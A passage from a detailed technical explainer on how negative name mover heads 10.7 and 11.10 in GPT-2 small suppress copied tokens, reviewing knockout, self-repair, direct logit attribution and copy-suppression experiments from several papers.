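This difference does not fit well with the claim that the two kinds of head differ only in what they write. Their attention may be determined in different ways, even though they usually attend to the same name. *Copy Suppression* found that the negative heads attend less to IO when the name movers are removed, so they may search for a word that the model is already about to predict. The "Mary" in "Mary Park" would match such a search about as well as the original. The forum experiment involved no patching, so it cannot confirm this.

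The shift also may not change what the negative heads write. Both mentions are the same token, and the copy score suggests that the heads would write against "Mary" from either position. The effect on the output depends on the heads' combined attention to the two mentions. If attention only moves between them, the push against "Mary" should stay about the same, but if the extra mention draws attention away from other words, the push should grow.

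## Measuring their effect against the name movers

How much heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit difference depends on how one measures it. What 10.7 writes directly to the output has about two thirds as strong an effect as what 9.9, the strongest name mover, writes. But removing 10.7 changes the logit difference more than removing any name mover does. Most of this discrepancy arises because later heads change their output when an earlier one is removed, and 10.7 is one of the heads that change most.

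### Direct effects on the output

Wang and colleagues plot the direct effects from their path patching search but don't print the values, so the search mainly gives the signs of the effects and a ranking of the heads. The TransformerLens notebook is more useful for numbers. It uses direct logit attribution, which splits the model's output scores by component.

The method works because the residual stream at END is a sum and only the final layer norm and the unembedding come after it. The layer norm divides the stream by a scale σ that depends on the whole vector, and this is the only step that is not linear. If one keeps σ at the value it takes on a given prompt, the logit difference is a sum over all components c:

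logit of IO − logit of S = Σ_c [o_c · (u_IO − u_S)] / σ + constant

Here o_c is the vector that component c adds at END, and u_IO and u_S are the unembedding vectors of the two names. Each term is the difference between the two names' projection scores, converted to the scale of the logits.

The constant comes from the layer norm's learned bias, which favours some names whatever the sentence. For example, it raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". The notebook uses every prompt twice, with the two people's roles exchanged, so that the constant cancels in the average. Over the eight prompts, the method gives a mean logit difference of 3.552, exactly what the model produces.

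Head 9.9 contributes +2.99 to this total, which multiplies the odds in favour of the correct name by about 20. Head 10.7 shifts the odds toward the wrong name by a factor of seven, so it contributes −ln 7, or about −1.95 (between −1.87 and −2.01 if seven is a rounded figure). This cancels about 65% of what 9.9 adds. The notebook also lists 9.6 as a large positive contributor and 11.10 as a large negative one, but gives no value for either.

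These two numbers leave 3.55 − 2.99 + 1.95 = 2.51 for the rest of the model, a net figure that includes the negative contribution of head 11.10. The logit difference of 3.55 is therefore the sum of large positive and negative contributions that partly cancel.

The totals for whole layers show the same opposition. Attention layer 9 supplies nearly all of the logit difference, while attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it. Layer 10's total is negative even though the layer includes the name mover 10.0 and four of the eight backup name movers. When the final layer norm and unembedding are applied to the residual stream at earlier points in the model, the logit difference on these prompts peaks after attention layer 9 and then declines.

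Eight prompts built from four pairs of names are a small sample, so the figures for individual heads could change noticeably with other names. These figures also cannot be compared directly with path patching results, because direct logit attribution uses no replacement sentence and leaves out any change the MLPs make to a head's output.

### What direct attribution leaves out

Direct attribution can exaggerate a head's importance because it ignores what later components do with the head's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* demonstrates this in a four-layer transformer, where some later heads read what an earlier head writes and remove it from the residual stream. Direct attribution gives the earlier head a large score and the later heads scores of the opposite sign, even though much of the earlier head's signal never reaches the output.

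A patching experiment in the TransformerLens notebook suggests that heads 9.9 and 10.7 are not another such pair, in which 10.7 would read the output of 9.9 at END and write its negative. The notebook runs the model on sentences in which S2 is the other person's name, which makes the other answer correct, and pastes in parts of single heads from the original sentences. For 10.7 and 11.10, pasting in the attention pattern changed the result considerably, while pasting in the value vectors, which hold the information a head moves from each position, barely changed it.

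The result fits a head that attends to "Mary" earlier in the text and lowers that name's logit. If 10.7 copied the name movers' output at END and reversed its sign, its value vectors should have mattered, because that output differs between the two sentences. How strongly 10.7 lowers the logit still depends on 9.9, through 10.7's attention.

### Removing heads from the circuit

A knockout measurement includes the effect of these reactions, while direct attribution does not. Wang and colleagues ran knockouts inside their 26-head circuit. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, then removed heads from the circuit itself. The scores below are mean logit differences.

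| Head tested | Heads already removed | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 |
| 11.10 | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 | +0.80 |
| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 |

On these figures, head 10.7 has 2.6 times the effect of 9.9, whereas 9.9 was well ahead by direct attribution. Of the 26 heads in the full results, only 0.1, 0.10, 4.11 and 5.5 have larger changes than 10.7. All four act early in the circuit and help detect that a name has occurred twice.

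The rows are not directly comparable, however, because each starts from a circuit with different heads missing. When 9.9 is removed, both negative heads and all the backup name movers are still present, and their responses hide much of the loss. When 10.7 is removed, 11.10 is already gone and cannot respond. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that every head in the circuit makes some difference, not to rank the heads, so they chose which other heads to remove to make that difference visible.

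Head 9.6 illustrates the problem, because removing it raises the score by 0.20 even though path patching shows that its direct effect helps the correct name. This is most likely because the remaining heads react to the removal in a way that raises the score by more than 9.6 had contributed. Wang and colleagues do not explain the rise, and they give no margins of error, so part of it could also be noise.

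### Two scores for the intact circuit

The removal results have no row in which a negative head is the only head removed. Calculating the effect of removing one alone requires the intact circuit's score, and the paper gives two values for it. The main text puts the circuit 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which makes its score 3.10. The row for 9.9 in the removal results starts from the intact circuit and gives its score as 2.62.

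The other removal results support 2.62. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers and then six of the backup name movers, one after another. Each of these rows starts at exactly the score where the previous one ended, as the scores fall from 2.62 to 0.81. The text and the removal results may describe slightly different versions of the circuit. According to the TransformerLens notebook, a revision of the paper added head 9.0 to the backup name movers and dropped 11.3.

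The effects of removing only one negative head depend heavily on which value is right:

| Score of the intact circuit | Remove 11.10 only | Remove 10.7 only | Sum of the two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.97 |
| 2.62 | +0.51 | +0.65 | +1.16 | +1.45 |

Under both values, removing the two heads together raises the score by more than the two single removals combined. If F is the score of the intact circuit, the excess is

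(4.07 − F) − [(3.13 − F) + (3.27 − F)] = F − 2.33

so the conclusion holds for any intact score above 2.33. Someone who removed the heads one at a time and added up the results would underestimate their joint effect, by a fifth if the intact score is 2.62 and by about four fifths if it is 3.10.

Removing both heads raises the score from 2.62 to 4.07, and the odds in favour of the correct name from about 14 to 1 to about 59 to 1. The new score is also higher than that of the full model, which has all 144 heads.

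### How head 11.10 covers for 10.7

Such an excess means that the effect of removing one head depends on whether the other is present. But only 11.10 can change its behavior when the other is removed, because it is in the later layer.

The removal results can be used to estimate how much 11.10's push against the correct name changes when 10.7 is removed. No attention head comes after 11.10, so the change in score from removing it is close to its own direct push. With 10.7 missing, that push is 0.80. With 10.7 present, it is 0.51 if the intact circuit scores 2.62, and only 0.03 if the circuit scores 3.10. A push of 0.03 would be hard to reconcile with the large direct effect that path patching found for 11.10, which is another reason to prefer 2.62. If 2.62 is correct, 11.10 pushes more than 50% harder once 10.7 is gone.

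In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues found a similar dependence on ordinary web text. They blocked the effect that head 10.7 has on the output through later components, but left its direct effect in place. The model's average prediction loss rose by 0.0016. It rose by only 0.0008 when they let head 11.10 keep receiving 10.7's output.

Their explanation is that 11.10 normally reads a residual stream in which 10.7 has already weakened the prediction, so it pushes less. If 10.7's effect is removed from 11.10's input but still reaches the output, 11.10 pushes at full strength and the model suppresses the word too much. By the same reasoning, when 10.7 is removed entirely, 11.10 reads a stronger prediction and makes up part of the missing push.

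The loss figures are small, and the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions hardly differed between the two conditions, which surprised McDougall and colleagues. The web text results alone would therefore be rather weak evidence, but the removals on the name task, which use a different measure, support the same conclusion.

### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. Knocking out the same heads in the circuit alone lowers it by 19%, from 2.62 to 2.11. Fewer heads can compensate there, because every head outside the circuit is already fixed at its average output. The difference suggests that some of the compensation in the full model comes from heads left out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues picked the eight backup name movers with an arbitrary threshold, keeping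 heads outside the other groups whose effect after the knockout exceeded 2%.

The TransformerLens notebook is a simpler case because it removes only one head, setting the output of 9.9 at END to zero on the eight prompts. Since 9.9 directly contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, the difference should fall from 3.55 to about 0.57 if nothing else changed. It fell only to 2.92, a loss of 0.63, which is about a fifth of the loss predicted by direct attribution. Other components therefore compensated for roughly 2.36.

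About 1.0 of that came from head 10.7, whose contribution went from around −1.95 to around −0.95, so it still opposed the correct name but only about half as strongly. The backup name mover 10.10 added another 0.8, and smaller changes elsewhere made up the rest.

The final layer norm cannot by itself account for these changes. Removing head 9.9 makes the residual stream at END shorter, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges every remaining contribution, by an average factor of 1.04 in the notebook. A uniform 4% increase is too small to produce the recovery of 2.36, and it would slightly strengthen head 10.7's push, which in fact halved.

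The notebook set the head's output to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average. Head 10.7 changed in the same direction in both cases, so the choice of method is unlikely to explain the change.

### Why the negative heads push less

The negative heads reduce the logit difference only because they attend more to Mary than to John. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name movers cause this unequal attention. They kept the sentence the same but, in the input to the negative heads, replaced the name movers' output with their output on a p_ABC sentence.

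The extra attention to Mary almost disappeared. Average attention to IO minus average attention to S1 was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The invented negative name mover in the previous section had a gap of 0.5 between its attention to IO and to S, and it lowered the logit difference by 1.5. With a gap of 0.08, it would lower the logit difference by only 0.24.

McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers entirely control how the negative heads behave on this task. The figure for 11.10 suggests that little else affects that head. The remaining 0.08 for 10.7 is small but not zero, so "almost entirely" would describe that head better.

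A gap of 0.08 in favour of Mary should also leave 10.7 with a weak push against the correct name, but Wang and colleagues found that its effect turned slightly positive. This may be because the gap counts only the first mention of John. If 10.7 also gave some attention to S2, its total attention to John could exceed its attention to Mary, and it would then lower John's logit more than Mary's. The interventions also differed, since one experiment removed the name movers and the other changed only what the negative heads received from them.

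The heads' weights point to the same dependence. McDougall and colleagues took 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small and calculated what each name mover would write at END when copying each name. They then used the QK weights of each later head to rank all 141 names by how much attention they would attract in response. For 10.7 and 11.10, the copied name had a median rank of 1 for every earlier name mover. The weights therefore direct the negative heads' attention to the name that a name mover has just written.

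McDougall and colleagues also split the attention score of 10.7 on a real sentence into the contributions of earlier components. An attention score is the product of a query from END and a key from the position under consideration, so the preference for IO over S1 is

Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1)

where q is what the head reads at END and k_IO and k_S1 are what it reads at the two names. Both q and the difference between the keys are sums over earlier components, which makes it possible to attribute Δs to pairs of them. The largest contributions paired 9.9 or 9.6 on the query side with the first MLP on the key side. Since the first MLP helps to identify the token at each position, head 10.7 seems to match what the name movers have written against the names in the text.

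It is less clear which part of the name movers' output 10.7 responds to. The simplest possibility is the direction that raises the logit for "Mary", since any head that detected this direction could find the name the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues added scaled copies of 9.9's output to the negative heads' query inputs, and attention to IO rose as the scale increased. Attention also rose when they added only the part along Mary's unembedding direction, so that direction is enough to attract some attention.

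Mary's direction accounts for only part of the contributions to Δs. For both 9.9 and 9.6, the part perpendicular to it was slightly larger than the part along it. The researchers do not know what the perpendicular part represents, so the evidence that the name movers influence the negative heads is stronger than the evidence about how the name movers do so.

### The share of self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. To measure how much of it each component provides, *Copy Suppression* compares direct contributions to the logit difference before and after the removal of the name movers. If x_c is the contribution of component c in the intact model and y_c is its contribution afterward, then

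share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all components downstream of the name movers. A head that goes from −2 to −1 counts for as much as one that goes from 0 to +1, because both raise the logit difference by 1. On this measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair.

The denominator adds changes with their signs, so a component that reacts in the unhelpful direction makes the total smaller and every other component's share larger. The figure is therefore a share of the net repair, not of all the change in the model. It is also not entirely clear which heads were removed. The text describes removing all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the plot includes the third, 10.0, among the heads that react.

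The formula gives a similar result for the TransformerLens example. When only head 9.9 is missing, head 10.7 changes by about 1.0, which is roughly 42% of the 2.36 that other components make up for. The figure comes from eight prompts and includes the small effect of the layer norm, but it suggests that 39% is at least the right order of magnitude.

The backup name movers provide much of the remaining repair in a different way. They raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, but they attend less to "Mary" when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit. In the test on 141 names, the name being copied had a median rank between 114 and 141 for backup heads 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 and 11.2, nearly the opposite of the negative heads' result.

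A test of methods for finding repairing heads can miss this distinction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three name movers, counts the eight backup name movers as the correct answers and treats all other heads as candidates. A method that picked 10.7 would therefore get no credit for it, although few heads do more to limit the damage. The scoring is reasonable for finding heads that take over copying the name, but not for finding every head that keeps the logit difference up.

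### Repair as the release of existing opposition

Head 10.7 pushes against a name because the name movers promote it, and when they stop, 10.7 attends to that name less. The same behaviour produces both its negative effect in the intact model and its contribution to self-repair. The term "self-repair" is misleading for 10.7 because it suggests that the head detects damage and responds to it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. A removal shows only what happens when a signal is gone, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on at some point from one that responds in proportion throughout. They therefore varied the strength of the signal gradually. They used pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers and set a chosen component to values between those it takes on the two prompts. A strength λ of +1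 is its normal value, 0 is the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. They found that the contribution E of a later component r follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r measures how the later component depends on the earlier one. If the slope is negative, the later component opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. The term own_r is what the later component contributes when the signal is neutral.

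Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from four larger models judging statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. They acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

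The measurements of head 10.7 fit this account fairly well. The head contributes about −1.95 in the intact model and about −0.95 without 9.9, and its direct effect is slightly positive without any of the three name movers. These figures come from experiments with different prompts and removal methods, so they cannot establish a linear relationship. But the change is gradual and in the direction Ahmad and colleagues would predict, with a small positive contribution remaining once the name movers' signal is gone.

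Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, on the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects. They found it in many later layers, but the amount varied considerably between heads. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, and they credited part of it to the final rescaling of the stream. In their own experiments, Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, which agrees with the minor role of the layer norm in the TransformerLens example.

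## Testing what the heads do on ordinary text

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from sentences where the correct next word is a name that already appears in the text. On these sentences, a head that suppresses repeated words will look harmful even if it usually helps. The name task alone therefore cannot show whether heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress correct answers in general or only suppress copying.

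McDougall and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities for head 10.7 by studying it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They conclude in *Copy Suppression* that the head mainly opposes copying, and that this also explains its behaviour on the name task.

### Copy suppression in three steps

Copy suppression, as they define it, consists of three steps:

1. Prior copying: earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
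2. Attention: the head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. Suppression: the head lowers that token's logit.

The main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The layers before head 10.7 copy "love" from earlier in the phrase and favour it as the next token. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, this raises the probability of every other token, including "war", so the head needs no information about "war". If "love" had a probability of 30%, lowering its logit by one would multiply the probability of every other token by about 1.23.

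The same steps occur in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" to END, and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Here, though, the copied word is correct, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. The definition also fits the earlier finding that 10.7 attends less to "Mary" when the name movers do not copy it.

Copying an earlier word is often wrong on web text. In one OpenWebText passage about "Adobe users", the model predicts "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess", although the next word is "passwords". In another, it predicts "cocaine" after "cocaine and" instead of "alcohol". Head 10.7 makes the wrong word less likely in both cases.

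### The cases where head 10.7 helps most

To see how common such cases are, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's effect on the output with its average and looked for places where the prediction loss rose. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. The researchers took a sample from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if it met all of these conditions:

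- One of the ten tokens that the model predicted most strongly at the input to head 10.7 already appeared in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

They read the model's intermediate predictions using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model.

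In the sample, 80% of cases met the conditions. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. But the sample covers only places where the head helps a lot, so it gives little evidence about places where the head has a small effect or makes the prediction worse.

The head acts mainly through its direct effect on the output, so the researchers could concentrate on what it writes there. Removing the direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while removing the head's influence through later components raised it by 0.0016. A footnote in the paper puts the direct effect above 0.05, which does not match the plotted value.

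### What the weights do across the vocabulary

The copy score covered only names, but the same kind of test works for the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues computed the matrix

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

where W_E holds the embedding vector of each token, MLP₀ is the first MLP and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The product has one column for each token that the head might attend to and one row for each token whose logit might change. The column for "love" gives the change in every logit if the head attends only to "love", apart from the scaling by the final layer norm. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit.

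The first MLP supplies the token's identity, as it does in the copy score. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after that MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5% of the column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "to". These percentages count every vocabulary entry equally, but function words make up much of ordinary text, so the weights alone could overstate how reliably the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. McDougall and colleagues therefore also tested head 10.7 on real text. When it gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

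In 42% of cases the attended token was among those ten, but another token fell further. That token was usually related to the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. In one example, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". Related tokens have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one also suppresses the others. McDougall and colleagues think this similarity explains only part of the effect, and suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

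For the head's attention, they computed a second matrix:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

Each row uses one token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting only that token. Each column represents a token that might appear in the text. For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in the row was on the diagonal. For example, if the model predicted "love" and the text contained every token in the vocabulary, the head would attend most to "love".

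This result needs a control because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens (tied embeddings). The vector for "love" in a query could therefore mean either that the model predicts "love" next or that "love" is the current token. A head that only attended to earlier copies of the current token might pass the test without responding to predictions.

As a control, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from each token's representation after the first MLP. A head that matches the current token should do well with these queries. For head 10.7, the median rank of the matching token worsened from 1 with unembedding vectors to between 64 and 79, depending on the version of the control. Head 3.0, which does look for copies of the current token, had a median rank of 2 with the control queries and about 1,900 with unembedding vectors.

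Head 10.7 therefore responds more strongly to a predicted token than to the current one. A median rank of 64 out of 50,257 is still far better than chance, so the head also has some tendency to match the current token.

### Keeping only copy suppression

The weight tests use idealised inputs. To estimate how much of head 10.7's behaviour on real text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and measured how closely the model's predictions matched the original ones.

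At a given position, each token S contributes a vector r_S to the head's output. The test applies two restrictions to the sum of these vectors.

The OV restriction limits what the head can write. From each r_S it keeps only the part along the unembedding direction of S itself, and only if that part is negative. With û_S for that direction, scaled to length 1,

r_S becomes min(0, r_S · û_S) û_S

The vector from "love" can then push against "love", but it loses any separate effect on other words.

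The QK restriction limits which tokens the head can act on. It ranks the tokens in the text by how strongly the model already predicts each one as the next token, keeps the vectors from the top 5%, and replaces the rest with averages. In the "love and war" example, the head keeps the vector from "love" but loses the information specific to words such as "fair" and "in".

The score compares this restricted head with a complete removal of the head's direct effect:

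effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA (for copy suppression-preserving ablation) is the average KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the restricted head. D_MA is the same average when the head's direct effect is replaced by its mean. The score is 100% if restricting the head leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it does no better than replacing the direct effect with its mean.

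With both restrictions, the score on OpenWebText was 76.9%. It was 81.1% with only the OV restriction and 95.2% with only the QK restriction. Among the 1% of predictions that changed most when the researchers removed the head's effect, the score with both restrictions was 88.1%.

Most of the shortfall comes from limiting what the head can write. However, the QK restriction is a lenient test, because it selects tokens but keeps the head's own attention weights for them. The 95.2% result shows that nearly all of the head's important effects come from tokens the model already predicts fairly strongly, but not how the head finds those tokens.

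### Limits of the 76.9% figure

The figure depends on the metric. KL divergence gives little weight to a token with a very low original probability, even if that token comes next and changing its logit strongly affects the loss. When McDougall and colleagues used the loss instead, the restricted head recovered 82% of the average change but only 45% of the average absolute change.

The gap arises because increases and decreases in loss can cancel in an average. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 0.2 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another. The average change is 0.05, but the average absolute change is 0.15. A restricted head could match the small average while getting both individual effects wrong. The 45% figure is therefore the better guide to how well copy suppression predicts the head's effect on the loss for individual tokens.

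Cancellation matters a great deal for head 10.7, because it makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves. But most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, so this is less of a flaw than it seems. The restricted head did better on the 1% of tokens with the most extreme changes in loss, where it recovered 73.3% of the absolute change.

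McDougall and colleagues also applied the same restrictions to every head in layers 9 to 11. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50%, even though most late heads are not negative heads. The method therefore seems to preserve much of what late heads do in general, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if the other heads scored near zero.

The account of the head's attention had the least support. In a stricter test, the researchers left how the head writes to the residual stream unchanged but recomputed its attention. For each token in the text, they used only the part of the residual stream that lay along that token's unembedding direction. This part recovered only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence, though it should have been enough if the head simply attended to the words that the model was about to predict.

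They then let the calculation also use the directions of related words, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. This raised the score to 61% on text they had not used for fitting. The improvement is substantial, but it required about 100,000 fitted numbers that do not come from the definition of copy suppression.

In 57 of 6,000 cases, the adjusted calculation still changed the model's predictions considerably, and in 39 of those the original head had attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that the calculation misses some instances of copy suppression, particularly with proper nouns, and that the head is not doing an entirely different job. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on a small number of cases.

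Simplifying the other side of the comparison also loses information. The researchers took tokens that attracted strong attention in cases where the head was most useful, and replaced the head's input at those tokens with their basic representation. Attention fell by a median of 0.09; before the change, it averaged 0.21. The head therefore also uses information that the model has added to a token's representation from context.

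McDougall and colleagues state that copy suppression makes up "at least 76.9%" of head 10.7's role. That claim is too strong, given the 45% on absolute loss and the high scores of other heads. The evidence that 10.7 lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to is much better than the evidence about what makes it attend to them.

### Repeated random tokens

Wang and colleagues observed that the negative heads also work against the correct token in repeated random sequences, and copy suppression explains this behavior too. Language models continue such sequences with induction heads. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. In their 2022 study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues also found heads that lower the logit of B, now called anti-induction heads.

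A head can do anti-induction through copy suppression, which is simpler than detecting the repeated pattern itself. In a sequence A B ... A, induction heads in earlier layers predict B at the second A. A copy suppression head then attends to the earlier B because the model now predicts it, and lowers B's logit without needing to compare the two occurrences of A.

McDougall and colleagues tested this connection in GPT-2, Pythia and other models. They scored each head by how much it reduced the model's prediction of the correct token in repeated random sequences, and of the indirect object in the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 scored highest on both. Including only these heads makes a correlation easier to find, but head 10.7's top score on random tokens shows that it doesn't act only on names.

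Heads that show anti-induction do not always show copy suppression on ordinary text, or vice versa. When the researchers compared repeated random tokens with web text instead of the name task, they found some heads that suppressed copied tokens in only one of the two settings, although 10.7 did so in both.

### Facts and false statements in the prompt

Other experiments make copying compete with factual recall. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. It preferred the false word in 96% of 10,000 prompts, all about facts it could complete correctly without the false statement.

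Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer most. Ortu and colleagues found that the heads favouring the truth mainly lower the logit of the copied word and do little to raise that of the true one, which suggests that they aren't recalling facts. A reproduction study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed the finding for GPT-2 small and the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

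These results leave open whether the heads suppress false words in particular or copied words in general. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished the two by changing how strongly 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the stated word. They multiplied this attention by a factor α and counted how often the model gave the true answer:

| α | True answers out of 10,000 |
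|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Strengthening the two heads' attention produced more true answers up to a point, but at α = 100 the model mostly gave neither word. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no comparable effect at moderate strengths, so the increase depends on these two heads.

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statement in the prompt with the true one. When they strengthened the heads, true answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Strengthening the heads should have done little harm if they suppressed only false words. The heads therefore suppress a stated word whether or not it is true, as copy suppression predicts.

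Another comparison also suggests that suppressing the false word helps most when the right one appears elsewhere in the prompt. In about 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Google Maps" does for a question about its developer. At α = 10, the model answered correctly on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest.

These interventions go well beyond normal operation. Attention weights normally add up to 1, but a weight of 0.2 becomes 2 when α is 10. Setting α to 0 is more natural because it only removes attention, and the true answers then fell from 412 to 65. This is evidence that the heads have a modest effect at their normal strength.

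### Other models and tasks

McDougall and colleagues repeated the test of whether each head attends to the token that the model predicts, this time in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that pushed most strongly against the correct name on the name task. GPT-2 medium, a larger model with the same basic design, therefore seems to contain heads like 10.7.

Head 19.1 in the same model lowers the logits of words it attends to, but it is not a general suppressor of copying. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* examined it on the Colored Objects task, where the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The model solves this task by copying a colour word, so a general copy suppression head should be active here. But 19.1 contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. It put most of its attention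 on the first token of the prompt, as heads often do when they are largely inactive, and typically less than 5% on the colour words.

Forcing 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 78.1%, because the head lowered the logits of whatever it attended to. It suppressed attended tokens as it had in the name task, but its normal attention pattern had not carried over to the colours. The study did not run this task on GPT-2 small, which performs poorly on it, so the result does not show how 10.7 would behave on the task.

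McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression heads in Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters, though the effect was weaker than in GPT-2 small. Pythia models do not have tied embeddings, so copy suppression does not depend on them. In the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions of Llama 2, the strongest candidates on web text, heads 26.28 and 30.24 respectively, had much smaller direct effects. They suggest that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the name task, the effects in Llama 2 were smaller still, and the heads did not divide into positive and negative groups. Copy suppression in a larger model is therefore not evidence that the model contains the same name circuit.

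Later work has mostly studied small or older models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined the name task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selected the head whose removal most weakened the preference for the correct name. These heads attend to S2 and lower the subject's logit, which helps with the task. Early in training, other heads already copied the subject's name, while the head that later suppressed it was nearly inactive. In the smallest model, that head gave S2 less than 1% of its attention at this stage and 93% at the end of training.

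This order is compatible with copy suppression, which requires something to suppress. However, Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether the suppressing heads respond to an earlier prediction of the subject's name or find the repeated name in some other way. In two GPT-2 models that another group had trained independently, they found that suppression again became important after an early stage in which information about the repeated name did harm, but a different head did the suppressing in each run. The labels 10.7 and 11.10 therefore identify heads in one set of weights, and a retrained GPT-2 small could have its negative heads elsewhere.

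*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes models, much smaller than GPT-2 small, that learn to sort lists of numbers. In some of them, one head copies a number and another attends to the same numbers but writes against them. This resembles copy suppression, but the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read what the copying head has written. It makes a small adjustment to the copying head's output, but it cannot be reacting to a particular mistaken prediction. Copy suppression also requires a head to respond to an earlier prediction, so showing that a head attends to certain tokens and writes against them is not enough evidence of it.

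### How much is known about head 11.10

The main percentages for ordinary text, including 84.70%, 95.72% and 76.9%, describe head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues applied the copy suppression restrictions to every head in the last three layers, including 11.10, but they did not analyse 11.10's weights or its behaviour on web text in the same detail.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" nevertheless describes both heads as performing copy suppression. The best evidence for 11.10 comes from the name task, where its extra attention to the indirect object depends almost entirely on the name movers.

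The results on repeated random tokens, 11.10's dependence on 10.7 on web text, and the "Redefine" prompts all extend this evidence beyond names. However, Campregher and colleagues strengthened the two heads together on the "Redefine" prompts, so their experiment does not show how much of the change 11.10 would produce alone. Copy suppression is the most likely description of 11.10 as well, but it is much less certain than for 10.7 how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text this explains.

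## Testing the explanation that the heads hedge

Head 10.7 lowers the logits of words that the model is about to copy, which reduces the average loss on web text. Before anyone had studied the head on ordinary text, Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name mover heads like this one "might help" the model hedge and so avoid a high loss when it makes a mistake. They did not test this idea in their paper.

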